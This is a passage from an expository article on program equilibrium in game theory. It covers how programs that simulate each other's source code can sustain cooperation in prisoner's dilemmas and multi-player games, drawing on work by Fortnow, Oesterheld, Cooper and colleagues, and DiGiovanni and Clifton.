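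Cooper and colleagues study a related arrangement in which the layers are assigned at random. Each player independently draws a whole number, sees what each of the others would do if they had drawn each lower number, and then chooses a strategy. A program that always outputs the same action without running another program is in effect always on the first layer.

### Charging for time

Fortnow allows programs to run for as long as they like but charges them for it. If both programs halt, with actions a₁ and a₂, and player i's program takes tᵢ steps, that player receives

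δ^tᵢ · uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests 1 − 10⁻¹². At that rate a million steps cost about a millionth of the payoff, and a trillion steps cost about 63% of it. Each player pays only for their own program's steps, because Fortnow did not want to punish one player for the other's slow program. He had set out the idea earlier in a blog post, *Discounted Time* (2008). Under a hard limit of one hour, an answer after 61 minutes is worthless, whereas most people would find it only slightly less useful.

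A charge this small does not stop the stalling exploit. A program that waits for a million steps and then defects against a cooperative default still earns about 2.999997. But the charge gives players another reason to abandon two FairBots that default to cooperation, because each copy uses its whole limit simulating an opponent that never finishes in time. A player who switches to CooperateBot still gets cooperation and avoids the charge for those steps.

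Fortnow's folk theorem uses unlimited simulation as a threat, as in the game of naming the higher number. Each player draws a random string of n bits and writes it into the agreed program. Each program then checks whether the opponent's text matches the agreed program apart from the string. If it does, the program combines the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and looks up the result in a table of action pairs. Otherwise, it runs the opponent without a limit and chooses the action that gives the opponent the lowest payoff.

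As long as one player draws their string fairly, every combined string is equally likely, so the other player cannot influence the result. The players can therefore use the combined string to coordinate their random choices. Suppose two drivers, Row and Column, meet at a narrow bridge. If Row goes first when a combined bit is 0 and Column goes first when it is 1, each goes first half the time and they never collide. With independent random choices, as in Tennenholtz's theorem, they would sometimes both go.

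The theorem applies to games with no negative payoffs. It shows that the players can come as close as they like to the payoffs of any coordinated plan, provided that δ is close enough to 1 and each player gets at least a certain minimum. Fortnow calls this minimum the pure minimax. In the proof, it works out as the most that player i can secure when the opponent knows i's action before replying:

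max over i's actions of (min over the opponent's actions of uᵢ).

In some games this is lower than the minimax payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Tennenholtz's programs can toss a coin, which guarantees ½ on average. Fortnow's players can choose their programs at random, but the programs are deterministic, so the punishing program can run a deviator's program to determine which side it will show and win every time. The minimum is 0, so the threat can enforce more unequal agreements.

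There is one further condition. For each player, some pair of actions must pay more than the minimum. Fortnow shows why with this game:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree to play (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half, for average payoffs of 1 and 3. Row can get 1 by playing U immediately, without reading Column's program. No action pair gives Row more than 1, so Row does better not to read if reading lowers its payoff even slightly. In any equilibrium with payoffs near 1 and 3, Row would therefore have to act at once and play U at least some of the time. Column would then do better by always playing L, so no such equilibrium exists. Tennenholtz's theorem allows payoffs of 1 and 3 because reading doesn't lower payoffs in his model.

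Reducing payoffs for time spent computing can also change which strategies are worth using. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss, and assumes that no quick method of perfect play exists. Without the reduction, perfect play is the only equilibrium. With δ at 1 − 10⁻¹², searching the whole game tree would leave a player with less than resigning immediately would, so perfect play is no longer an equilibrium. Fortnow suggests, without proving it, that players would search a few moves ahead and then estimate their chances, as people and chess programs do.

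In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) point out that some games have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs, and they give conditions under which one does exist. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium if tossing a coin reduces a player's payoff slightly more than choosing a side directly. A player who tosses a coin could instead choose whichever side does at least as well and avoid the extra deduction, so neither player tosses one in equilibrium. But if both players choose directly, the loser wants to switch.

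Discounting payoffs for running time, unlike setting a fixed limit, gives an opponent no final step to wait for and no top level to recognise. However many steps a program has already taken, the next thousand reduce the remaining payoff by the same fraction. The discount gives players a reason not to submit naive FairBot, but it does not make any simulation stop. Fortnow's agreed programs avoid the regress by comparing texts, so if the two programmers add different comments, the texts no longer match, each program runs the other, and neither halts. Both players then get 0, whereas two CliqueBots with different comments would get almost 1 each.

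## Stopping the simulation at random

A program can also end the chain of simulations at random. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a FairBot that cooperates at once with a small probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of its opponent:

```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the opponent's code:
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on own code and play its answer
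```

He offered it as a less fragile replacement for CliqueBot. The program makes a new random draw every time it runs, whether in the real game or inside a simulation, and it sets no limit on steps or depth.

### Why two copies halt and cooperate

Let A and B both be ε-grounded FairBot. A(B) cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs B(A), which cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs A(B) again. The probability that none of the first n draws stops the chain is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

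Let L be the average number of runs in a chain. The first run always takes place, and with probability 1 − ε it starts what amounts to a new chain:

L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, a chain has 100 runs on average, including the original. Each player's real program starts its own chain, so a game takes about 200 runs. Fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 500 runs.

The last run in a chain cooperates without simulating anything. Every earlier run copies the answer of the run it called, so both players cooperate with certainty and earn 2 each. Comments and coding style make no difference, because neither program compares texts.

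The random clause also determines which of the two consistent outcomes occurs. If both programs defect when they stop at random, both always defect. If Row's program cooperates at a random stop and Column's defects, the result depends on which stops first, and with equal values of ε each player cooperates about half the time.

The simulations end even if only one of the programs has a random clause. Naive FairBot never stops by itself, but when it plays ε-grounded FairBot, the chain still ends at one of ε-grounded FairBot's random draws. With ε = 0.01, the chain has about 200 runs on average, instead of the 100 it has when both programs are ε-grounded.

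### Why defection does not pay

Suppose Row submits ε-grounded FairBot, and Column submits a program that cooperates with probability p when it reads Row's code. Row then cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)p.

Under the standard payoffs, Row's cooperation is worth 2 to Column whatever Column does, and Column's own defection adds 1. Column therefore earns

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

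When ε is below ½, Column's expected payoff rises with p and reaches a maximum of 2 at p = 1. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot earns 1.02 and a program that cooperates half the time earns 1.51. A second ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with the first and earns 2, so the two programs are in equilibrium. If ε is above ½, Column does better by defecting, because Row so often cooperates without simulating Column.

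The upper bound on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector, and keeps the other two at 1 and 0. Row's cooperation then raises Column's payoff by 3, so ε can be as high as ⅔. The note also shows that ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with proof-based programs.

Small changes to the random clause can destroy the equilibrium. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post, points out that NicerBot, whose probability of cooperating is ε higher than the probability it predicts for its opponent, is not a best response to itself. With ε = 0.01, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time gets full cooperation from NicerBot and earns 2.01, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

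The equilibrium calculation uses the same p for Column's simulated and real runs because Column's program reads identical code in both when it plays against ε-grounded FairBot. With a depth limit, the code would differ, and Column's program could use the difference to tell which run it was in. Column's program can still recognise ε-grounded FairBot and defect, but then it also defects in the simulation, and Row responds to that defection. Cooper and colleagues compare a simulated program to a player in a repeated game who never knows which round is the last, because the game may end after any round.

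This argument assumes that programs receive only source code and fresh random numbers. If Column's program could read a clock, or measure how much memory the paused runs occupy, it might detect that it was inside a simulation. It could then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3.

### Against a program that does the opposite

Naive FairBot and ContraryBot have no consistent outcome, and neither halts against the other. If ε-grounded FairBot replaces naive FairBot, both programs halt with probability 1. Let q be the probability that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. ContraryBot does the opposite of a simulated run, so it cooperates with probability 1 − q, and

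q = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q), which gives q = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.01, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 50.25% of the time and ContraryBot 49.75%. They earn about 1.49 and 1.51.

The two programs' probabilities are consistent with each other, even though no pair of definite actions is. But a program's simulation of its opponent matches the opponent's real action only about half the time, because the simulation and the real run use different random numbers. In matching pennies, if the first player copies the action it simulates and the second does the opposite, each wins about half the time, which is close to the best either can guarantee.

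### Nested simulation as a repeated game

Oesterheld's construction works for other two-player games too. The general program has an opening action, which it plays with probability ε, and a response rule, which it applies to the simulated action of its opponent:

```
with probability ε: play the opening action
otherwise: run the opponent on own code and apply the response rule to its answer
```

Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can supply these two parts. ε-grounded FairBot uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's last move.

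The runs in a chain, numbered from the inside out, correspond to the rounds of a repeated game. The innermost run is round 1, where a program acts with no earlier action to respond to. Each later run responds to the one before it, and the outermost run is the last round, which produces the player's real action. When both programs use the same ε, a chain has exactly n runs with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. This is also the probability that a repeated game lasts exactly n rounds if it ends with probability ε after each round.

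Both players move in every round of a repeated game, but each level of a chain of simulations contains only one program. A chain can still correspond to the game because each strategy depends only on the opponent's previous move. Row's chain follows the sequence that determines Row's move in round 5, which depends on Column's move in round 4, which depends on Row's in round 3, and so on. Column's chain follows the other sequence, from Column's move in round 5 to Row's in round 4 and so on.

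The payoffs match as well. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, the defector earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later one. If the game ends with probability ε after each round, the defector's average payoff in the last round is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is exactly what DefectBot earns from ε-grounded FairBot. The two chains usually have different lengths, but with the standard payoffs this doesn't affect the averages, because each player's action adds the same amount whatever the other does. In other games it can.

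Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies behind them. One is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. When DefectBot plays ε-grounded FairBot, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε and FairBot earns 1 − ε, a gap of 3ε, or 0.03 when ε = 0.01. In the repeated game, tit-for-tat falls behind a constant defector by the same amount, all of it in the first round.

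Kovarik and colleagues prove a related result for players who can jointly simulate their situation, including the simulations inside it. Such a game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discounting, for any number of players. Because every player would have to agree to this arrangement, Kovarik and colleagues predict that people would use it only when everyone expects to gain.

Response rules can do more than copy. Suppose each player can give the other between 0 and 10 units, and each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. A program could open with 0 and then give one unit more than its opponent gave, up to 10. With ε = 0.01, a copy of this program gives the full 10 units to another copy with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, although both open with nothing. But the two copies are not in equilibrium, because they get about 9.5 each on average, while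 an opponent that always gives 9 units usually receives 10 back and averages 10.8. Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in 2026, expects that rules that punish are probably enough to describe the possible equilibria, but that a robust program might sometimes move in a slightly more cooperative direction.

Many well-known strategies need more than the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the player's own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it also needs to know that action. Grim trigger defects forever after a single defection, so it needs the whole history. Cooper and colleagues note that, because of this restriction, the two-player equilibria fall short of those in Tennenholtz's theorem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to players who have private information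 and whose programs also decide whether to reveal it.

### The cost of a small ε

A small ε makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain. The table uses the standard payoffs.

| ε | Average runs per player against a copy | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
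| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Filan objects that most of these runs are wasted, since the programs call each other back and forth without producing new information. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a compiler could remove most of the work. If it recognised both programs, it could sample the length of the chain directly, start with the opening action of whichever program stops, and apply the response rules in turn. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the opening action is "cooperate" and each rule returns its input unchanged, so the compiler could replace the whole computation with "cooperate". It would only need to recognise a few common patterns, as ordinary compilers do.

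Long chains can prevent cooperation if the opponent has a deadline. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The post warns that BudgetBot can time out against ε-grounded FairBot. How often this happens depends on ε and on how many runs of ε-grounded FairBot fit in one second. With ε = 0.01, BudgetBot times out 37% of the time if 100 runs fit, and under 1% of the time if 500 fit.

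The post also describes two attempts to avoid nested simulation. The first program runs the opponent once against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent cooperates. An opponent can exploit this program by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input. The second program edits the opponent's code, replacing every simulation of itself with "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited code can still defect. It correctly approves ε-grounded FairBot, but it cannot approve its own copy because the copy contains no such simulation to replace, so two copies defect against each other.

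If payoffs fall with computing time, as in Fortnow's model, two ε-grounded FairBots are only approximately in equilibrium, because either player gains slightly by switching to CooperateBot, as with FairBots that default to cooperation. If one player does switch, the other can get a payoff of 3 by playing DefectBot.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

If there is no penalty for running time, ε-grounded FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, while DefectBot would earn 3. Filan calls this sad. Real tournaments attract careless entries, and a program that cooperates with all of them gives up points. Oesterheld replies in the same interview that it is not obvious how bad this is, and that it is hard to fix.

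His first argument is that the best response to CooperateBot depends on who wrote it. A rock with "cooperate" written on it has no strategy behind it, so a player loses nothing by defecting. But someone who knows the literature might submit CooperateBot as one draw from a random hierarchy of FairBots, whose next level, FairBot-1, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Suppose a player adds an exception to ε-grounded FairBot so that it defects against CooperateBot. Ignoring ε, the player then gains 1 against each CooperateBot (3 rather than 2) and loses 1 against each FairBot-1 (1 rather than 2). The exception raises the player's total score only if there are more CooperateBots than FairBot-1s.

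Oesterheld also points out that people consider tit-for-tat reasonable even though it cooperates with constant cooperators. As he recognises, the comparison supports his case less than it first appears to. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see whether the opponent reacts. In a program game, a player can't test whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, because the opponent responds to the player's code, and a program that defects has different code.

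One proposal is for the program to first check whether the opponent's program ever reads its input, and defect if it doesn't. Two ε-grounded FairBots with this check still cooperate, since both read their input. The check catches the simplest CooperateBots, but Rice's theorem rules out a version that catches all of them. Oesterheld thinks that anyone trying to win a tournament should include many checks of this kind, though he finds them unsatisfying as a solution.

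Another option is to test the opponent against DefectBot, as the proof-based program PrudentBot does. In a simulation-based program, the test might look like this:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent on DefectBot's code
    if it cooperates: defect
    otherwise: run the opponent on own code and play its answer
```

The test works against CooperateBot but ruins cooperation between copies. Each copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so at every level of the chain there is a small chance that the test mistakes a copy for a CooperateBot. These chances add up. If q is the probability that two copies cooperate with each other, then

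q = ε + (1 − ε)²q, which again gives q = 1/(2 − ε), or about one half.

Running the test three times, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates every time, raises q to about 0.9999 when ε = 0.01. The program then earns 2.99 against CooperateBot. But an opponent can pass the test by defecting against DefectBot's exact text and cooperating with everything else. Oesterheld objects more generally that how an opponent treats DefectBot need not show how it would react if this player defected.

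Filan would prefer to test the opponent by simulating it against a version of the player's own program that defects, but he sees no clear way to define that version. One could run the opponent and overwrite its stored prediction in memory, but he doubts this would be the right method even where it is possible. Oesterheld suggests the idea makes more sense in games where programs can run each other but cannot read each other's source code. In such a game, a program could replace every call to itself with "defect" and see what the opponent does.

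Oesterheld therefore now thinks that how to treat CooperateBot depends on the setting. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in a typical tournament fundamentally don't work, and he would try to exploit those. But if he knew that the opponent's author had published on program equilibrium, he would take seriously the chance that a CooperateBot was part of a more elaborate plan.

### Opponents that do not halt

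A random stop ends chains of simulations that keep returning to ε-grounded FairBot, but it cannot interrupt an opponent that loops by itself. Against StallBot, ε-grounded FairBot halts only if it stops on its first draw, so with ε = 0.01 it runs forever 99% of the time.

If the rules count a stalled program as a defector, as Oesterheld suggests in the 2022 note, StallBot earns 1.02, the same as DefectBot. Under Fortnow's payoffs, StallBot earns nothing, but it lowers ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff to 0.02. Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and compare a program only with alternatives that halt with probability 1 against the same opponents. For more general programs, they add restrictions to stop players from stalling on purpose.

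A player who cannot rely on such rules can add a step limit, with defection as the default. Two FairBots that have only a step limit always reach it, but two ε-grounded FairBots usually finish before reaching it. If the limit allows 1,000 runs and ε is 0.01, each copy defects in about one game in 23,000, so mutual cooperation fails in about one game in 11,600. An opponent gains nothing by stalling past the limit, because the program then defects. The two copies are not exactly in equilibrium, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would avoid those rare failures, but no switch can gain a player more than about 0.00004.

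An opponent can also prevent ε-grounded FairBot from halting without containing a loop. Suppose Column's program runs ε-grounded FairBot twice and cooperates only if both runs cooperate. Each run of Row's program now leads to two more with probability 1 − ε, so the simulations multiply faster than the random draws can stop them. Let h be the probability that Row's program halts. It halts if it stops at once or if both of the runs inside Column's program halt:

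h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below ½, the smaller one is the true probability of termination, which is about 1% for ε = 0.01. Even an opponent that only takes a second sample as a precaution can therefore restart the regress.

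## Random stopping with three or more players

An opponent that runs ε-grounded FairBot twice is unusual in a two-player game. With three players, every program has two opponents, and the obvious extension of ε-grounded FairBot runs both of them unless it stops immediately. Each of those runs may then start two more.

### Branching simulations

A run halts if it stops at once or if both of the runs it starts halt. The same condition holds for the opponent that takes two samples, so the probability of halting is again ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below ½. To see why it is not 1, let f(t) be the probability that the simulations end within t levels. With ε = 0.1, f(0) is 0.1, f(1) is 0.109 and f(2) is 0.1107. The values keep rising but never pass 1/9, or about 11%. The three real programs make separate random draws, so all three halt with probability 1/729.

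A larger ε helps, but it has to be so large that the programs would mostly act without simulating anyone. The average running time is finite only if each run starts fewer than one new simulation on average, which requires ε above ½ with three players and above 8/9 with ten. Cooper and colleagues show that varying the number of simulations at random doesn't help. If the average number is above one, the programs sometimes run forever, and if it is exactly one, they halt but their expected running time is infinite.

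### Simulating one opponent at random

In some games, one simulation is enough. Take a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. If all three cooperate, each gets 3, while a lone defector gets 4. Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies one opponent chosen at random. If player 1 always defects, each of the others defects with probability p, where

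p = (1 − ε)/2 + p(1 − ε)/2, which gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The first term covers simulations of player 1, and the second covers simulations of the third player, who also defects with probability p. With ε = 0.1, p is about 82% and player 1's payoff falls from 3 to about 2.36. Player 1 doesn't gain by defecting as long as ε is at most ⅓.

This works because everyone is punished after a defection, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which it matters who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to every player or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 is a referee who can leave the payoffs alone or move 3 from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6.

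Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. The referee's penalty would take only 3 from player 2, and a defection by player 3 in return would take another 3, so deterring player 2 requires both. Suppose the referee simulates one of the two at random. About half the time it simulates player 2 and takes 3 from player 2. The other half it simulates player 3, who is defecting only in response to player 2, and takes 3 from player 3 to give to player 2. These transfers cancel out on average, so player 2 gains 5, loses 3 to player 3's defection, and ends up about 2 ahead. If the referee simulates player 2 more often, player 3 can defect instead.

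### Setting the time step in advance

Cooper and colleagues' repair is to decide how deep the simulations will go before any of them starts. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. Its time step is the position of the first number below ε. A program at time step 1 acts at once, and a program at a later step runs the others at earlier steps:

```
given the other programs and a random sequence:
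    s = position of the first number below ε
    for t = 1 to s − 1:
        run every program, including this one, on the sequence
            without its first s − t numbers
        record their actions as round t
    apply the policy to the recorded rounds and play the result
```

The policy is a strategy for a repeated game, such as "cooperate until someone defects". Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so the program is at time step 3. It removes the first two numbers and runs every player's program on 0.04, 0.81 and so on. Those runs are at time step 1, and their actions form round 1. It then goes back to the original sequence, removes just the first number, and runs every player's program on 0.35, 0.04, 0.81 and so on. Those runs are at time step 2, so they reconstruct round 1 before they act, and their actions form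 round 2. The program then chooses its action in response to both rounds.

Every simulation takes place at a lower time step than the run that started it, so the nesting must end, however many opponents each run simulates. If the programs use different values of ε, the same argument works with steps counted by the smallest one. A program cannot detect whether numbers have been removed from its random sequence, because a shortened random sequence looks like any other.

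The programs also halt against many opponents of other designs. An opponent that runs each of them twice no longer restarts the regress if it passes on the sequence of random numbers it received, removes at most some fixed number c of them, and never runs itself directly. The simulations then end, at the latest, when c + 1 numbers in a row are below ε, which eventually happens with probability 1. The guarantee does not cover an opponent that draws new numbers for its second run.

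### Storing results

Although the programs halt with probability 1, their average running time is infinite when ε is small. With three players, a program at time step s runs three programs at each earlier step, and each of those does the same. The total number of runs, including the original, is therefore 4ˢ⁻¹, or 262,144 at time step 10. Each further step multiplies the number of runs by 4, while the step's probability shrinks only by a factor of 1 − ε, so the average is infinite.

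Almost all of these runs are duplicates. At time step 10 there are only nine shortened sequences and three programs, so there are only 27 different simulations. A program given the same opponents and the same random sequence always returns the same action, so the computer can store each result and look it up the next time, which is called memoisation. This reduces the average to 27 simulations for each real program with ε = 0.1, and to 297 with ε = 0.01. The policy also has to process a longer history at later steps, but if it can do so in polynomial time, the average running time is polynomial in 1/ε. Oesterheld's original program could not reuse results because each run made a new random draw.

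### Three pirates with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues first suppose that all the programs read the same random sequence. They call these programs correlated ε-grounded programs. All the real programs with the same ε are then at the same time step, and their simulations reconstruct the same history.

Their folk theorem covers any payoffs the players can reach by randomising jointly, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. For small enough ε, some set of correlated ε-grounded programs is an equilibrium with those payoffs. Tennenholtz's theorem also covers payoffs equal to the minimax but allows only independent randomisation.

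Programs may also have private random numbers, which another player's simulation cannot reproduce. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulating program records a special marker instead of an action, and its policy can punish that as a deviation. The rule depends only on whether the program read the numbers, because Rice's theorem rules out a general check of whether they affected the output.

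In the main example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra gold, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two pirates hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0. A lone defector gets 14, and the rest of the gold falls into the sea.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.
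- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

Pirate 1's payoffs, when the other two act alike, are these:

| Pirate 1 | Others cooperate | Others defect | Others hire lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| defects | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| hires a lawyer | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Two lawyers can limit any pirate to a payoff of 9, so the theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three pirates cooperate and get 10 each. The policy is to cooperate if every recorded action is "cooperate", and otherwise to hire a lawyer.

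Suppose pirate 1's program first defects at some time step. If the real game is at that step, pirate 1 gains 4. If it is at a later one, both other programs have recorded the defection and hire lawyers, so pirate 1 loses at least 1. Once a game has reached a given step, it is at its last step with probability ε. The expected gain is therefore at most

4ε − (1 − ε) = 5ε − 1,

which is zero or less when ε is at most 1/5. With ε = 0.1, a pirate who always defects averages 9.5.

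### Where shared randomness could come from

The players can supply shared randomness themselves by each writing a random string into their program. The programs combine the strings, much as Fortnow's do, and use the result to generate as many numbers as they need. But a finite string limits how high the time step can go, and a program at the highest possible step could determine that it is not being simulated, and then defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that longer strings would make this too hard to compute and too rare to matter, but they leave the details to later work.

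DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, instead assume an outside signal that detects how deeply the running programs are nested and draws one random number for each level. Each program can read the numbers for its own level and the next, but it can't read which level it is on. Copies at the same level therefore stop together.

Their players have private information, which makes stopping harder. In their example, country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2 without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack. So country 2 keeps its strength secret. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they fight. A program that reveals information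 only to programs that reveal theirs and keep to the agreement could prevent the war.

A program that stops at random can't simply play the agreed action, because that action may depend on everyone's information. DiGiovanni and Clifton give each program two tasks, disclosing its information and choosing an action. The nesting ends when the random numbers at two successive levels both fall below ε. Programs asked to disclose then do so unconditionally, so programs asked to act have the information they need.

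The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 2% of u. To make sure they halt, the programs cut some simulations short, so they occasionally punish an opponent that would have cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues' programs need no outside signal that tracks nesting, because they control the depth by shortening the sequences they pass on. According to Cooper and colleagues, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can read an opponent's probabilities directly, so a single simulation of each opponent shows whether it is keeping to the agreement. A correlated ε-grounded program gets only one sampled action from each run, and uses the whole history to decide how to respond.

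### Three pirates without shared randomness

An uncorrelated ε-grounded program follows the same steps but uses its own private random sequence. It passes a shortened version of that sequence to the programs it simulates, so its simulations are coordinated with one another but not with the other players' real programs. The halting and running-time results still hold, but the pirates' equilibrium does not.

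Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that looks at the number just after the first one below ε, defects if that number is below ¾, and otherwise cooperates. Another program's simulations never remove this number, so every simulated copy of pirate 1's program within that program reads the same value and makes the same choice. Pirate 2's program therefore has at least a one in four chance of reconstructing a history in which pirate 1 always cooperated. The same is true of pirate 3's program. Whether either program detects the defection is independent of whether the other does and of what pirate 1 really does.

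If the others punish by hiring lawyers, each does so with probability ¾ at most. Both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, for an average of 13:

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10¾.

If they punish by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 from every defection, and gets 10 from cooperating only when neither of the others defects:

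(¾ × 14) + (¼ × 1/16 × 10) = 10 21/32.

Both results are above 10, and Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two punishments brings pirate 1's payoff below the lower result. The table gives pirate 1's average payoff for other probabilities of defecting, assuming each of the other pirates detects and punishes the defection with the same probability.

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Others punish by defecting | Others punish by hiring lawyers |
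|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.72 | 10.88 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.66 | 10.75 |
| 1 | 14 | 9 |

Punishing by defecting deters occasional defection, and hiring lawyers deters constant defection, but neither deters a pirate who defects three times in four. Shared randomness solves this problem because the two lawyers then appear together, and pirate 1 cannot defect in the real game independently of what the other programs detect.

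### What private randomness can still enforce

The pirates' payoffs depend on combinations of actions, since one lawyer is useless against a defector but two are decisive. In many other games, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. Economists call such payoffs additively separable. Average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, so it doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

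The referee's game is one of them. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects, then defect themselves. The referee uses the recorded rounds to identify who defected first and penalises that player. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so defecting is a net loss when ε is below 1/6.

For games in general, the condition settles all but borderline cases. Suppose a player deviates with some probability q, and each of the others independently detects the deviation with probability q and punishes the action it observed. Uncorrelated ε-grounded programs can enforce the agreement if some fixed punishments would leave the player worse off after every such deviation, but not if no punishments can prevent the player from gaining by deviating this way.

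The longer memory helps even with two players. In a version of the trust game, one player is supposed to be greedy about half the time. That player's program can alternate between greed and generosity, and the other player's program can punish greed that comes at the wrong time step. Oesterheld's original program responds only to the last action, so it cannot distinguish permitted greed from a deviation.

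### The limit for all simulating programs

A more elaborate program might do better than these, but finding out how much better requires specifying which programs count. Oesterheld told Filan that people in this field usually treat robustness as an intuitive idea and don't formalize it. Cooper and colleagues instead consider a specific class, simulationist programs, which use the other programs only by running them and may run them only against the submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

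Without the last condition, a program could still compare texts through simulation. It could run ε-grounded FairBot against a probe that cooperates only with one exact text. FairBot would usually copy the probe's answer, which would reveal whether FairBot's own text matched.

The theorem also requires that the programs still halt if someone replaces one of them with another that halts on all the same inputs. This excludes programs that punish a wrong action by looping forever.

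In any simulationist program, the depth to which simulations nest for a given random sequence is something like a time step. A player can submit a program that measures this depth and deviates only at depth d or more. To detect the deviation, another program must simulate a run of depth d or more, so its own simulations must go deeper than d. A player who wants to catch deviations must therefore sometimes simulate more deeply than the player who deviates.

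In the pirates' game, this makes full cooperation impossible without shared randomness:

1. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least ¾, and suppose pirate 1 defects at depth d or more.
2. Punishing by defecting fails, because pirate 1 still gets at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. The others must hire lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer in response, pirate 2 must do so with probability at least ¾. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach depth d + 1 or more with that probability.
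4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects at depth d + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth d + 2 or more with probability at least ¾. But d was the greatest depth it reached that often.

Each program would have to simulate more deeply than the other. Tennenholtz's programs do secure 10 for each pirate, because every other program can detect a changed text with certainty. Simulation tolerates differences in wording, but in this game it loses the cooperative equilibrium unless the programs share their random numbers.

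### Equilibria that remain uncharacterised

The theorem gives a condition that every equilibrium of this kind must meet, but nobody has shown that suitable programs exist whenever the condition holds. For two players, Cooper and colleagues show that the condition permits a large class of efficient outcomes, roughly those that no mixture of small deviations could improve for both players. It is not known whether programs can achieve all of these outcomes.

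Better programs might take several independent samples of an opponent at earlier time steps to estimate how often it deviates. They might also use different distributions of time steps for different players, which could matter in a game between a government and 99 citizens. The government gains 1 by becoming a dictatorship but loses 100 if every citizen evades taxes. A citizen gains 1 by evading taxes in a democracy.

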